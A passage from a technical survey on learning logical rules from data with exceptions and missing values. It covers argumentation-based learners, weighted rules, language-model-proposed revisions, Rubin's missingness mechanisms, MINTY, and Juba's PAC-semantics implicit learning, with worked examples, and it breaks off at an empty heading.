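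Another semantics is sometimes a better choice than the grounded one. In another example, two people are both Quakers and Republicans, but only one is a pacifist. Their records are identical, so no rule that doesn't name individuals can separate them under the grounded semantics, and X-ABALearn fails. Under the other four semantics, it learns that normal Quakers are pacifists and normal Republicans are abnormal Quakers, with a matching exception for Republicans. These rules allow each person to be a pacifist or not, and one acceptable set agrees with the labels. The failure under the grounded semantics at least alerts the user to a missing condition or a wrong label, which the successful result can hide.

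### Running times

De Angelis and colleagues measured learning times on the public datasets acute (120 cases), breast-w (699) and autism (704). They used five-fold cross-validation and limited each run to 900 seconds. The baseline was their 2024 system, ASP-ABAlearnB, which supports only the stable semantics. The table gives times in seconds for all the examples and for a 15% sample.

| System and semantics | Acute, all | Breast-w, all | Autism, all | Breast-w, 15% | Autism, 15% |
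|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ABALearn, admissible | 0.06 | 1.76 | 1.94 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| X-ABALearn, complete | 0.41 | timeout | timeout | 7.01 | 9.96 |
| X-ABALearn, preferred | 0.40 | timeout | timeout | 7.14 | 10.10 |
| X-ABALearn, stable | 0.32 | timeout | timeout | 5.09 | 7.27 |
| X-ABALearn, grounded | 121.60 | timeout | timeout | 705.66 | timeout |
| ASP-ABAlearnB, stable | 0.17 | 18.21 | 59.52 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

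The admissible semantics was fastest, but on the acute data its rules had an accuracy of 49% and found every positive case, which implies that they labelled every case positive. The other four semantics reached 100% accuracy. The grounded semantics was by far the slowest and had no advantage here, because the frameworks learned under these four semantics were stratified and so had the same single acceptable set.

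Much of the delay comes from the way X-ABALearn represents the problem. With half of the breast-w data and the stable semantics, a run took 544 seconds on average, of which the learning steps took 7, the search for acceptable sets took 2, and preparing the program and replacing its variables with names took 535. De Angelis and colleagues expect optimising this last step to help. Until then, under the semantics used to learn the exception in the legal case, the method is practical only for small problems.

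The 2024 paper compared ASP-ABAlearnB with ILASP. ASP-ABAlearnB took 16 seconds on breast-w and 23 seconds on autism, while ILASP reached the 15-minute limit on both. On a smaller version of acute, ILASP reported that no solution existed, because its permitted conditions included no predicates for exceptions. When the experimenters added these by hand, ILASP found a solution in about 37 seconds, compared with 0.04 seconds for ASP-ABAlearnB. The comparison shows the advantage of inventing such predicates automatically, but it is weaker evidence of the two systems' relative speed when they have the same vocabulary.

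### Weights instead of exceptions

A system can also keep a rule that has counterexamples and trust it less. Khan, Gherardini and colleagues (2026), in *CLARK*, give every learned rule a numerical weight. A model ω, which here is one complete description of a patient, has the probability

```
Pr(ω) = exp( Σ wᵢ nᵢ(ω) ) / Z
```

where wᵢ is the weight of rule i, nᵢ(ω) is the number of cases in which ω satisfies that rule, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two models differ only in that one of them violates a rule of weight 2 once, the other is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable. A violation therefore makes a model less likely without excluding it.

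CLARK starts from a graph of associations in patient data and turns each link into a weighted rule. In every round, a rule learner proposes new rules, and the system fits their weights to the training data and discards any whose weights are unstable when it resamples the data. The accepted rules update the graph for the next round. One of the three rule learners keeps a candidate only if it raises the likelihood of patient records not used for fitting. Khan and colleagues report better classification on two medical datasets.

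Weights suit random errors, since no general exception would describe them, but they suit the legal case less well. If the rule that trustworthy witnesses are reliable failed for every inadmissible testimony, lowering its weight would make all witnesses count for less, including those whose testimony was lawful. The weighted program would contain the right exception only if a rule learner proposed it.

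### Language models that propose revisions

Folding can only use properties that appear in the data or the rules, and it has no information about which of them make sense as exceptions. A language model might correctly rank coerced testimony above living in another town as a reason to disregard a witness. Several recent studies therefore use a language model to propose the rules and a formal program to test them.

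In *Inductive Learning of Logical Theories with LLMs*, Gandarela de Souza, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) give language models feedback from a formal inference engine while the models try to induce a theory. They grade the tasks by how the rules depend on one another, so failures can be linked to particular kinds of structure. In the legal case, the feedback could be that the current rules convict mary, and the model would then have to decide which rule to change.

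In *Description Logic Concept Learning using Large Language Models*, Barua and Hitzler (2025) translate examples and background knowledge into natural language, and a pretrained model writes a formal definition of the concept. Their baseline, Concept Induction, works mostly by formal reasoning. Any translation into natural language has to preserve the difference between unknown and false. "David is not listed as male" and "David is not male" require different repairs, and a fluent summary can easily replace one with the other.

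A formal check can reject proposals that do not fit, but it can't choose between those that do. For example, all five repairs for david would pass. A rule that passes may still fail on new cases, as the results on the ABD benchmark showed. If a language model selects one repair because of what it learned in training, that choice adds an undeclared assumption.

The choice may also vary between runs. *Can LLM Aid in Solving Constraints with Inductive Definitions?* (2026) describes LLM4Ind, a tool that uses language models in proofs about structures such as lists and trees. Its evaluation includes benchmarks of 168 and 156 proof tasks and compares four language models at different sampling temperatures, which control how much the output varies. Any valid proof completes a proof task, but in rule revision two runs could resolve the conflict about david differently, one by doubting the record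 and the other by adding an exception. Neither set of rules would classify the next female parent on file as a father, but the two would differ on david's sex.

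## Assumptions about why facts are missing

Learners such as ACL and INTHELEX assume missing facts one at a time. A large database can have millions of gaps, so its users usually make one assumption about all of them, often without noticing, when they choose a formula for scoring rules. Take this rule:

```
lives_in(X, C) if citizen_of(X, C)
```

*AMIE* (Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues, 2013) presented a program that finds rules in databases. One rule it found in YAGO2, a database of about 948,000 facts, was that people live in the country of which they are citizens. Suppose a database lists the citizenship of 100 people, each of whom is a citizen of one country and lives in one country. The recorded country of residence matches the rule's prediction for 40 of them and differs from it for 20. The other 40 have no recorded country of residence.

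### Three answers to one question

The confidence of a rule is the share of its predictions that are right. The 40 people without a recorded residence can enter the calculation in several ways:

```
Closed world            true / all predictions                 40/100 = 0.40
Partial completeness    true / (true + different value)        40/60  = 0.67
No assumption           from true / all predictions            40/100 = 0.40
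                        to (true + no value) / all predictions 80/100 = 0.80
```

Using the closed-world figure means assuming that none of the 40 people lives in their country of citizenship. The figure correctly describes what the database contains, but it is a poor estimate of how often the rule is right.

AMIE uses the second formula. For a rule with body B and head r(x, y), it divides the number of correct predictions by the number of pairs (x, y) for which B holds and the database contains some value r(x, y′). This relies on the partial completeness assumption that if the database has one value of an attribute for a person, it has all of them. For a single-valued attribute, the assumption holds whenever the recorded value is correct. It is much stronger for an attribute such as a person's children, where it implies that nobody with a recorded child also has an unrecorded one.

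Partial completeness alone implies nothing about the 40 people without a recorded residence. Using 0.67 as an estimate for all 100 people requires a second assumption, that those 40 resemble the other 60.

The range from 0.40 to 0.80 covers every way of filling in the missing values, but it depends on the recorded values being correct and on each person living in only one country. If people could live in several countries, the 20 people recorded as living in a different country might also live in the predicted one, and the upper limit would rise to 1.

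Galárraga and colleagues tested the first two formulas on predictions that were not in YAGO2. They compared these predictions with a later version of the database and checked a sample of those still unresolved against Wikipedia. The ten rules with the highest confidence under partial completeness made 135,000 predictions, of which 39% were right. The 30 rules with the highest closed-world confidence made only 113,000, of which 32% were right.

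They also measured how well each figure estimated the precision of a rule's new predictions. For the 20 most precise rules, the closed-world figure was wrong by 0.76 on average and the partial completeness figure by 0.32. Across all the rules, the average errors were 0.33 and 0.29 respectively. The partial completeness figure is therefore more accurate, but an average error of 0.29 is too large to treat 0.67 as the probability that a new prediction is right.

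Aleph's option for data without negative examples instead assumes that randomly generated facts are false. They nearly always are, but they rarely test a rule. One of Aleph's rules was that people are politicians of the place where they live. A random pair of a person and a place seldom matches that person's home, so it seldom counts against the rule. Among roughly the first 3,000 predictions of each system, 27% of Aleph's were right, compared with 66% of AMIE's.

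### Rubin's three mechanisms

Whether the 40 people resemble the other 60 depends on the missingness mechanism, the process that decides which values reach the database. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and missing data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore this process, and statisticians still use the classification that grew out of his work. If R indicates whether a value is missing, the three classes are:

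```
Missing completely at random (MCAR)   P(R | observed, unseen) = P(R)
Missing at random (MAR)               P(R | observed, unseen) = P(R | observed)
Missing not at random (MNAR)          R depends on unseen values even given the observed ones
```

Data would be missing completely at random if a disk failure had destroyed 40 residence records at random. The remaining 60 people would be a random sample of the 100, and 0.67 would be a fair estimate for the rule. Rules with extra conditions would also keep their confidence, apart from sampling error. The textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* calls this mechanism convenient but often unrealistic.

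Now suppose that the database also gives everyone's age, and that younger people more often leave the residence field blank:

| | Over 40 | 40 or under | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in country of citizenship | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Lives elsewhere | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| No recorded residence | 10 | 30 | 40 |

If the gaps depend only on age, the data are missing at random. Within each age group, the people without a recorded residence then resemble the rest. The rule is right for 32 of 40 older people (0.80) and 8 of 20 younger ones (0.40). As each group has 50 members, the confidence for all 100 is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.60. The figure of 0.67 is too high because older people, for whom the rule works better, make up two thirds of the recorded cases. But the mechanism does not distort a rule that includes age:

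```
lives_in(X, C) if citizen_of(X, C) and over_40(X)
```

Its confidence under partial completeness is 0.80, which is the right figure.

Rubin showed that likelihood and Bayesian methods can ignore the missing-data mechanism if the data are missing at random and the parameters of the mechanism are distinct from those of the data. The analysis still has to use the ages of all 100 people rather than drop everyone with a missing value, which would give 0.67 here.

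The gaps may also depend on residence itself. Suppose local authorities supply the records and often lose track of people who move abroad. If half of the 100 people live in their country of citizenship, and the authorities record 80% of those and 40% of the others, the database will contain 40 matches and 20 mismatches, as before, but the rule's true confidence will be 0.50. Adding age to the rule does not remove this distortion, because people living abroad are still under-represented within each age group.

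Even this mechanism leaves some rules intact. Suppose that passport records are complete, and consider the rule

```
renews_at_embassy(X) if lives_abroad(X)
```

where "abroad" means outside the country of citizenship. Of the 20 people on record as living abroad, 14 renew their passports at an embassy, so the confidence is 0.70. The authorities miss many people abroad, but if they miss embassy users and others abroad equally often, the 20 are still representative of everyone abroad. The mechanism distorts the rule that predicts residence, but it doesn't distort this rule, which has residence as a condition.

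Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, show how such a rule can help to correct the distorted one. Of the 40 people on record as living in their country of citizenship, 4 renew at an embassy (0.10). Of all 100 people, 40 do. If h is the share who live in their country of citizenship, then

```
0.10 h + 0.70 (1 − h) = 0.40,   so   h = 0.50
```

This recovers the true confidence even though the data are missing not at random. It requires that embassy users are as likely as others to have a recorded residence, both among people living abroad and among those living at home. If the equation had given an h below 0.40 or above 0.80, that requirement would not have been met.

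### Declaring a gap lost or irrelevant

Researchers in rough set theory, which describes categories that the available data cannot separate exactly, let users declare what each missing value means. In *A Rough Set Approach to Data with Missing Attribute Values*, Grzymala-Busse distinguishes four kinds of missing value. The two main ones are "lost" values, which were recorded but are no longer available, and "do not care" conditions, where the original value was irrelevant. Bouthinon and colleagues drew a similar distinction in their bird example.

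The declaration affects the induced rules through blocks, the sets of cases that share a value. A case with a lost residence belongs to no residence block, while a case with a "do not care" residence belongs to all of them. In the passport example, 22 of the 40 people without a recorded residence renew at an embassy:

| Rule | All gaps "lost" | All gaps "do not care" |
|---|---|---|
| People abroad renew at an embassy | 14/20 = 0.70 | 36/60 = 0.60 |
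| People at home renew at home | 36/40 = 0.90 | 54/80 = 0.68 |

A learner that requires a confidence of at least 0.65 would accept the first rule under one declaration and reject it under the other. Under the mechanism described above, "lost" gives the right figures. "Do not care" describes these gaps poorly, because residence strongly affects where people renew their passports.

Experiments on six datasets at the University of Kansas found that "lost" was the better interpretation for three of them and "do not care" for one, with ties on the other two. *An Experimental Comparison of Three Rough Set Approaches to Missing Attribute Values* describes such tests. The experimenters replaced between 10% and 100% of the specified values in six well-known datasets with each kind of gap, which gave 30 new versions of each dataset, and measured error rates by ten-fold cross-validation. They removed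 values regardless of whether they were relevant, so "do not care" was often a false declaration. The error rates measure how well each convention predicts, not whether a user has described real gaps correctly.

Falsely declaring a value missing can be useful. Grzymala-Busse and Grzymala-Busse, in *Improving Quality of Rule Sets by Increasing Incompleteness of Data Sets*, started with complete data and replaced some known values with gaps to obtain better rules. Removing values may make a learner less likely to rely on accidental details. But it also makes the dataset harder to audit, because a gap no longer means that someone failed to record a value.

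### Rules that rarely need a missing value

Another approach is to learn rules that rarely depend on missing values. *MINTY* (Stempfle and Johansson, 2023) does this with rules whose conditions are joined by "or". Such a rule is true if any condition is recorded as true, false if all are recorded as false, and unknown otherwise. Each true rule adds its coefficient to a score.

One of their examples predicts the change in a patient's score on a cognitive test over two years, where a higher score means worse cognition. The patient, Anna, has no recorded marital status and no measurement of the protein PTAU:

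| Rule | Coefficient | Anna's record | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMSE ≤ 26 or Alzheimer's diagnosis | +4 | MMSE is 24 | +4 |
| TAU ≤ 191 or PTAU ≤ 17 | −5.2 | TAU is 170, PTAU missing | −5.2 |
| Married | +3 | missing | 0 |

MMSE is a short test of mental ability, and TAU is another protein measurement. The missing PTAU value makes no difference, because TAU already makes the second rule true. But the method treats the missing marital status as "not married", which is a closed-world assumption about one cell. It therefore predicts a change of −1.2, an improvement. If Anna is married, the prediction should be +1.8, a decline.

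MINTY discourages rules of the third kind by penalising them during learning. It chooses a set of rules S and coefficients β that minimise

```
(1/n) Σᵢ [ (β·aᵢ − yᵢ)² + Σ_{k in S} (γ ρᵢₖ + λₖ) |βₖ| ]
```

Here aᵢ lists which rules are true for patient i, yᵢ is the actual outcome, and ρᵢₖ is 1 if the value of rule k is unknown for that patient. The parameter λₖ penalises long rules and large rule sets, and γ penalises reliance on missing values.

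The table gives R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model explains, followed by the share of test cases for which the model needed a missing value. XGBoost is a widely used method that combines many decision trees.

| Data | MINTY, γ = 0 | MINTY, moderate γ | MINTY, γ = 10,000 | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.64, 40% | 0.63, 28% | 0.62, 0% | 0.58, 55% |
| House prices | 0.72, 61% | 0.72, 48% | 0.46, 0% | 0.69, 84% |
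| Life expectancy | 0.91, 73% | 0.90, 61% | 0.00, 0% | 0.94, 82% |

On the Alzheimer's data, where the missing values occurred naturally, the rules could avoid them with almost no loss of performance because demographic details and test scores were nearly always available. In the other two datasets, Stempfle and Johansson had deleted 10% of the values completely at random, so no feature was always available. The strictest setting left few useful rules for house prices and none for life expectancy. So although a rule's confidence is easiest to estimate when values are missing completely at random, this mechanism is the hardest for a learner that tries to avoid missing values altogether.

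*Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to decision trees, sparse linear models and combinations of trees. Training minimises the expected prediction error plus α times the probability that a prediction needs a missing value. Trees suit this method because the value of one variable can determine whether another is needed. In the paper's example, an ordinary tree for diagnosing cognitive impairment begins with a brain scan that 77% of the patients never had. The new tree begins with the MMSE score and uses the scan only if that score is low. It never needs a missing value, and its AUC, the probability of ranking an impaired patient above an unimpaired one, is 0.73, compared with 0.74 for the ordinary tree.

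A linear model lacks this flexibility because it needs every feature it uses for every patient. In a combination of trees, each additional tree can only increase the reliance on missing values. Even so, the methods greatly reduced that reliance across real datasets, in some cases from 100% to 0%. The confidence intervals for their accuracy mostly overlapped with those of the ordinary models.

Using these learners assumes that the mechanism that produced the gaps will be the same when the model is in use, but it doesn't require knowing which of Rubin's mechanisms that is. The tree for cognitive impairment works because the patients with low scores had scans. In a hospital that scans patients for other reasons, the tree could again require scans that nobody performed. This assumption is easier to check than Rubin's, since the hospital can count how often the tree tests a missing value.

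### Which assumptions the data can refute

Mohan and Pearl represent a missingness mechanism as a graph. Each variable is a node, and each variable with gaps has an extra node R that determines whether its value is visible. Arrows represent causes. The residence data are missing completely at random if no arrow leads to R from age or residence. An arrow from age to R makes the data missing at random, and an arrow from residence to R makes them missing not at random.

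Leaving out an arrow is an assumption that the data can sometimes contradict. If the residence data were missing completely at random, older and younger people would lack a recorded residence about equally often. In the table, 10 of the 50 older people and 30 of the 50 younger ones lack one. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times, so the data refute the assumption.

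The data cannot refute the weaker assumption, that the gaps depend only on age. Testing it would require comparing the residences of people with and without a recorded residence, and the second group's residences are unknown. Mohan and Pearl prove that data can refute "missing at random" if and only if at least two variables have gaps.

Suppose some people's occupations are also missing. If the data are missing at random given age, then among people of the same age with a recorded residence, those living abroad should lack a recorded occupation as often as those at home. Say the occupation is missing for 4 of the 32 older people at home and 6 of the 8 abroad. This refutes the assumption and suggests an arrow from residence to the gaps in occupation. But it does not show whether residence also affects its own gaps, which is what matters for the rule about citizens. Mohan and Pearl prove that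 we cannot test whether, given the other variables, a variable affects its own gaps.

Some models that allow data to be missing not at random also have testable consequences. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) discusses models in which the gaps in each variable may depend on the missing values of other variables but not on its own.

A declaration of "missing at random" also has to specify which definition it uses. Seaman, Galati and colleagues found in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* that authors have used the term inconsistently. The test with occupations applies to the definition in terms of whole variables. Rubin's original definition concerns the particular values missing in each record, and Mohan and Pearl note that no data can refute the assumption when it is defined this way.

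### An assumption that fits the data and is false

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, prove a general version of this limit. They split a fitted model into three factors:

```
f(observed | R) × f(R) × f(unseen | observed, R)
```

The recorded data constrain the first two factors but not the third. Molenberghs and colleagues replace the third with the one implied by "missing at random". The new model fits the recorded data exactly as well as the original but predicts different values for the missing data.

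For the residence data, "missing at random" implies that unrecorded people live at home as often as recorded people of the same age. Compare this with a world in which the authorities lose track of people abroad:

| | On record at home | On record abroad | Unrecorded, at home if missing at random | Unrecorded, at home in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40 | 32 | 8 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 40 or under | 8 | 12 | 12 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

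The declared assumption gives the rule a confidence of 0.60, but the true figure is 0.50. No analysis of the recorded residences and ages can reveal the error, because both accounts of why facts are missing imply the same records. Collecting more records in the same way would only make the estimate of 0.60 more precise.

An analyst who suspects this problem can declare a weaker assumption. For example, the analyst might know that the authorities lose track of people more easily when they live abroad than when they live at home. Unrecorded people are then no more likely to live at home than recorded people of the same age, which limits the confidence to between 0.40 and 0.60. This range is less precise than a single figure, but it contains the true value.

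Narrowing it further requires new information about the missing values. Mohan and Pearl mention studies that trace a random sample of the people whose values are missing. If investigators traced 20 of the 40 unrecorded people, they should find about 10 living at home if the data are missing at random, but only about 5 in the scenario described here. They would have to find nearly all 20, though, because people who live abroad may also be the hardest to trace.

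## Guarantees from partly observed examples

In the residence data, at least 40 of the 100 people live in their country of citizenship, because 40 records show it. This is true whatever caused the gaps. Theoretical work extends this reasoning to conclusions that take several steps to prove, and calculates how many records a learner needs before it can apply them to new cases.

### Rules that hold with high probability

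Valiant proposed PAC-semantics in 2000 as a standard for judging learned rules. The letters stand for "probably approximately correct". In classical logic, a formula is valid only if it is true in every possible situation, so a single exception is enough to make a rule invalid. PAC-semantics instead refers to the distribution D from which the examples come:

```
φ is (1 − ε)-valid if   Pr[φ is true of a case drawn from D] ≥ 1 − ε
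```

If 5% of the birds in an aviary eat fish, "birds here do not eat fish" is 0.95-valid.

Ordinary proofs still work under this standard, but the errors of the premises can add up. Juba (2012), in *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics*, states that if k premises together imply φ, and the i-th premise is (1 − εᵢ)-valid, then φ is at least (1 − ε₁ − ... − εₖ)-valid. Twenty 0.99-valid premises guarantee that the conclusion is at least 0.80-valid, and a hundred guarantee nothing. Without more information about D, no better bound is possible, because the premises may all fail in different cases.

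A rule's validity counts every case that doesn't meet the rule's conditions as a success, whereas its confidence excludes those cases. If 3% of the birds are penguins, "penguins fly" is 0.97-valid even if no penguin flies. When a rule's conditions hold in a share b of all cases, (1 − ε)-validity guarantees only that its confidence is at least 1 − ε/b. A rule with high validity can therefore have low confidence if its conditions are rarely met.

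### Records with hidden values

This work uses a model that Michael published in 2010 to describe how examples become incomplete. Each example starts as a complete case drawn from D. A masking process then replaces some of its values with "unknown" and leaves the rest unchanged. Which values are hidden can be random and can depend on any of the values, including the hidden ones.

*Query-driven PAC-Learning for Reasoning* (Juba, 2019) gives three examples of masking processes, which hide some of the values in the data. A study may record the same attributes for everyone and omit the rest. A noisy transmission may lose each value with probability one half. In a survey, people with an unusually high or low income may decline to state it, which makes the data missing not at random. Another masking process occurs when authorities lose track of people who move abroad.

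### Implicit learning, step by step

Juba's 2012 method, implicit learning, decides whether a query φ holds in nearly all cases, given declared knowledge H. He illustrates it with an aviary where all birds fly unless they are penguins, and penguins eat fish. A visitor at feeding time notices that most of the birds don't eat fish.

```
Knowledge H:   flies or penguin
               eats_fish if penguin
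Query φ:       flies
```

The method goes through the records one at a time:

1. It substitutes the recorded values into H and φ and simplifies both.
2. It tries to prove the simplified query from the simplified knowledge.
3. If it finds no proof, it counts a failure.

After m records, it accepts the query if there are at most εm failures, and otherwise rejects it. Four kinds of record could occur in the aviary:

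| Recorded | Knowledge after simplifying | Query proved |
|---|---|---|
| does not eat fish | flies or penguin; not penguin | yes |
| eats fish | flies or penguin | no |
| nothing | flies or penguin; eats_fish if penguin | no |
| flies | eats_fish if penguin | yes, the query is already true |

When the proof fails on a partial record, the bird may still be able to fly, since a bird that eats fish may be a gull. But if the proof works, the query follows in every completion of that record, including the true one. The method thus applies a skeptical test to each record and needs no assumption about why values are missing.

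For the residence data, the method would count the 40 matches as successes and everyone else as a failure. Declared knowledge can raise the number of successes. For example, if only residents may be on a country's electoral register, and 6 of the 40 people without a recorded residence are on the register of their country of citizenship, the number rises to 46.

The method assumes H without testing it. If some penguins in the aviary refuse fish, it will wrongly conclude that they fly. Its guarantee applies to the implication "if H, then φ", so anyone relying on φ alone has to subtract the share of cases in which H is false from the guaranteed rate.

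### How many records are enough

The sample size follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over independent records is likely to be from its expected value. Let q be the probability that the proof fails on a random record, and F the share of failures among m records. For any margin γ,

```
Pr[F ≤ q − γ] ≤ e^(−2mγ²)
```

Suppose that "if H, then φ" is false in more than ε + γ of all cases. The proof fails in each of them, so q is greater than ε + γ. The method accepts the query only if F is at most ε, which would put F more than γ below q. To limit the probability of this mistake to δ, we need

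```
e^(−2mγ²) ≤ δ,   so   m ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2γ²)
```

For a margin of γ = 0.05 and an error probability of δ = 0.01, this gives 4.605 / 0.005 = 921.03, which rounds up to 922 records. If ε is 0.10, the method accepts the query when at most 92 proofs fail. An implication that is less than 0.85-valid then has at most a 1% chance of being accepted.

The formula doesn't depend on the number of attributes or possible rules. Reducing the margin to γ = 0.01 raises the requirement to 23,026 records. Greater certainty requires far fewer additional records. With γ = 0.05, reducing δ to 0.001 brings the total to only 1,382.

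This calculation applies to a single query chosen before anyone looks at the records. An analyst who tries 1,000 queries on the same data, and wants at most a 1% chance of wrongly accepting any of them, has to divide δ by 1,000, which raises the requirement to 2,303 records. The records must also be independent draws from the population to which the conclusion will apply, so a sample from one aviary gives no guarantee for another.

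### Why the records must witness a formula

Juba also proves when implicit learning will accept a query, because a method could avoid accepting false queries by rejecting every query. H alone usually does not imply φ, so proving φ requires extra formulas from the data. In the aviary example, the extra formula is "this bird does not eat fish".

A record witnesses a formula if its recorded values are enough to evaluate the formula directly. For example, a record witnesses "A or B" as true if it shows that A is true or that B is true. When a record witnesses an extra formula as true, that formula simplifies to "true", and the proof no longer needs it as a premise. The method can therefore use a learned rule without writing it down. If the recorded values don't settle the formula, the proof lacks a premise it needs.

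The method therefore accepts with probability at least 1 − δ if the extra formulas complete a sufficiently simple proof and a random record witnesses all of them as true with probability at least 1 − ε + γ. With the figures above, 95% of records would have to show that the bird does not eat fish. Suppose 97% of the birds don't eat fish, but the keeper mentions fish only in the records of birds that do. No record then witnesses the formula, every proof fails, and the method rejects a query that is true of at least 97% of the birds. Unfavourable gaps can make the method reject a true query, but they don't make it more likely to accept a false one. There is no guarantee for queries that meet neither condition.

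The definition of witnessing is strict. A record that doesn't mention flight does not witness "This bird flies or does not fly", even though the statement is true in every completion. Juba argues that more generous definitions would probably take too much computation. The proofs must also be simple enough to find. In one version, the proofs are limited to s clauses in memory at a time, and the search time grows with the number of attributes n as n^(2(s−1)).

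### First-order rules, noisy measurements and abduction

The original method works with a finite list of atoms. *Implicitly Learning to Reason in First-Order Logic* (Belle and Juba, 2019) extends it to rules about infinitely many things, provided the query is about specific named ones. The proof relies on the knowledge applying in the same way to every name it doesn't mention, so it is enough to check the names in the knowledge and the query, plus a few new ones. Suppose everyone is a graduate or a professor, and everyone except charles is a graduate. To show that logan is a graduate, the method needs to consider only charles, logan and one arbitrary other person.

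This version returns an estimate instead of accepting or rejecting. With probability at least 1 − δ, an estimate from ln(2/δ) / (2γ²) records is at most γ above the true validity of the implication and at most γ below the rate at which records witness suitable extra formulas. For the margin and error probability used above, this takes 1,060 records. The second bound also requires the records to witness those formulas for enough different names. The method can't determine whether everyone is a graduate, because no finite record can witness a statement about infinitely many people.

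Measurements can be imprecise as well as missing. *Learning Implicitly with Noisy Data in Linear Arithmetic* (Rader, Mocanu and colleagues, 2020) represents each measurement as an interval and assumes that it contains the true value. A missing measurement is an unbounded interval. The paper proves that its method gives the same guarantees for linear arithmetic, needs the same number of records as the original method, and runs in polynomial time.

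Their example is a fitness watch that calculates stress as heart rate − 5 × (oxygen − 90) and alerts the wearer if the result exceeds 50. The declared knowledge limits oxygen to between 90% and 100%. If the watch has no oxygen reading but knows that the heart rate is at least 101, stress is at least 101 − 50 = 51, and the proof succeeds. The proof succeeds for two of the three readings, and the watch accepts with ε = 0.4. Three readings illustrate the procedure but are far too few for a useful guarantee.

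Rader and colleagues also ran the first experiments on implicit learning. They compared it with IncaLP, a program that first learns an explicit model, at optimising a quantity under linear constraints. In a problem about minimising pollution, IncaLP found no model in 25%, 59% or 68% of 120 runs, depending on the noise and outliers in the data. When it did find one, its estimate on noisy data was closer to the true minimum than implicit learning's, but nearly always lower than any achievable level. Implicit learning's estimates were always achievable. Because the noisy intervals covered the true value only about 95% of the time, Rader and colleagues set the required validity to 95%.

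Two other extensions change what a query can be about. *Polynomial-time probabilistic reasoning with partial observations via implicit learning in probability logics* (Juba, 2018) uses partial examples to test statements about probabilities and averages. The mask may again depend on all the hidden values, but the user can't declare that two quantities are independent. *Learnability with PAC Semantics for Multi-agent Beliefs* (Mocanu, Belle and Juba, 2023) applies implicit learning to what one agent knows about another's knowledge, such as what a card player knows about an opponent's. It assumes that observations never contradict what the agent already knows.

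Implicit learning can also support abduction. In the *E. coli* example, somebody had to supply the probabilities of the glucose and lactose levels. In Juba's earlier work on learned abduction, the data determine which explanations are valid and how plausible each one is. *Learning Abduction Under Partial Observability* (Juba, Li and Miller, 2018) extends this to partial examples and lets the user declare knowledge about the missing data. In the aviary, the user could declare that "penguins eat fish", which links a bird's unrecorded species to its recorded diet. The paper shows that implicitly learned rules and declared knowledge can together support an explanation. If a small explanation exists, it also gives a much better guarantee for the difficult case in which explanations may have exceptions.

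### An answer without a rule

Implicit learning outputs a decision, along with a separate proof for each successful record. An auditor can check the declared knowledge, repeat the proofs and count the failures. But the output contains no general statement, such as "birds here do not eat fish", that a keeper could dispute. Juba acknowledges in the 2019 paper that such proofs may not be interpretable enough for human oversight.

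Implicit learning is also efficient because it never has to choose an explicit rule. When every candidate rule has exceptions, finding the best one is hard, even if the rules only join conditions with "and". An efficient general algorithm for that task would also solve another learning problem that researchers believe is intractable.

The 2019 paper offers query-driven learning as an explicit alternative. The method starts from the query and works backwards through statements that would help to prove it, adding to its knowledge base each one it reaches that no record contradicts. It returns one proof, which lists the learned statements among its premises.

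In the aviary, the search could go from "flies" to "not a penguin" and then to "does not eat fish". But if nobody records species, no record contradicts "no bird here is a penguin", so the learner would adopt that statement and stop. Juba rules this out by assuming that whenever a candidate statement is false of a case, the masked record shows this with probability at least η. Here, η is zero for statements about species. One remedy is to declare that only statements about food can be learned premises.

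The required number of records now depends on η and on the length of the proof. If a set of premises is not jointly (1 − ε)-valid, each record contradicts it with probability at least εη. Proofs of at most B bits offer about 2^B sets of premises, and the records must expose all the bad ones:

```
2^B × e^(−εηm) ≤ δ,   so   m ≥ (B ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (εη)
```

With ε = 0.10, δ = 0.01 and B = 100, which is enough for simple chains of inference over 20 facts, the learner needs 1,479 records if η is one half. If a mask hides each value with probability one half and a statement involves three attributes, η is only guaranteed to be at least one eighth, and the requirement rises to 5,914 records. η generally can't be determined from the records, because that would require knowing how often a statement is false without the record showing it.

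A skeptical variant avoids this assumption by adopting a statement only if it is witnessed true in every record. By the same calculation without η, it needs 740 records. But a single bird with no record of its diet would prevent it from learning that birds here don't eat fish.

| | Implicit | Explicit, no counterexample | Explicit, always witnessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | decision and a proof for each successful record | one proof with learned premises | one proof with learned premises |
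| Succeeds if the extra formulas are | witnessed in at least 95% of records | true in every case | witnessed in every record |
| Soundness depends on the mask | no | yes, through η | no |
| Records in the example | 922 | 1,479 | 740 |

The numbers of records are not exactly comparable, because the implicit method guarantees a validity of 0.85 here and the explicit methods guarantee 0.90. The difference in the second row matters more in practice. One recorded fish-eater makes both explicit learners discard the rule about food, whereas the implicit method counts it as one more failure. Juba leaves a version that tolerates such exceptions to future work and expects it to be much harder computationally.

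Some conclusions also do not rest on a single simple premise. Suppose patients qualify for a vaccine if they are over 65 or pregnant. Half the records show that the patient is over 65, and the other half show that the patient is pregnant. The implicit method proves that every patient on record qualifies. An explicit learner that can add only simple facts cannot prove this, because neither fact is true of all the patients. A version that can learn clauses could adopt "over 65 or pregnant", which an auditor could then check against later records.

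In some applications, the learned premises are more useful than the answer to the query. Juba suggests starting from a definition of legitimate behaviour and transactions known to be legitimate. The learner looks for recorded properties that would guarantee legitimacy under that definition. A bank could check new transactions for those properties and investigate the ones that lack them.

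## Treating a neural network's outputs as assumptions

The records considered so far consist of symbols, even if some are missing. With images, a program first has to work out which symbols they show, and often nobody has recorded the answer. *Abductive learning* (Zhou, 2019) sets out a framework for this case. A neural network labels the images, and the system treats the labels as assumptions that it may change if they conflict with declared rules. The network then trains on the changed labels.

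### The training loop

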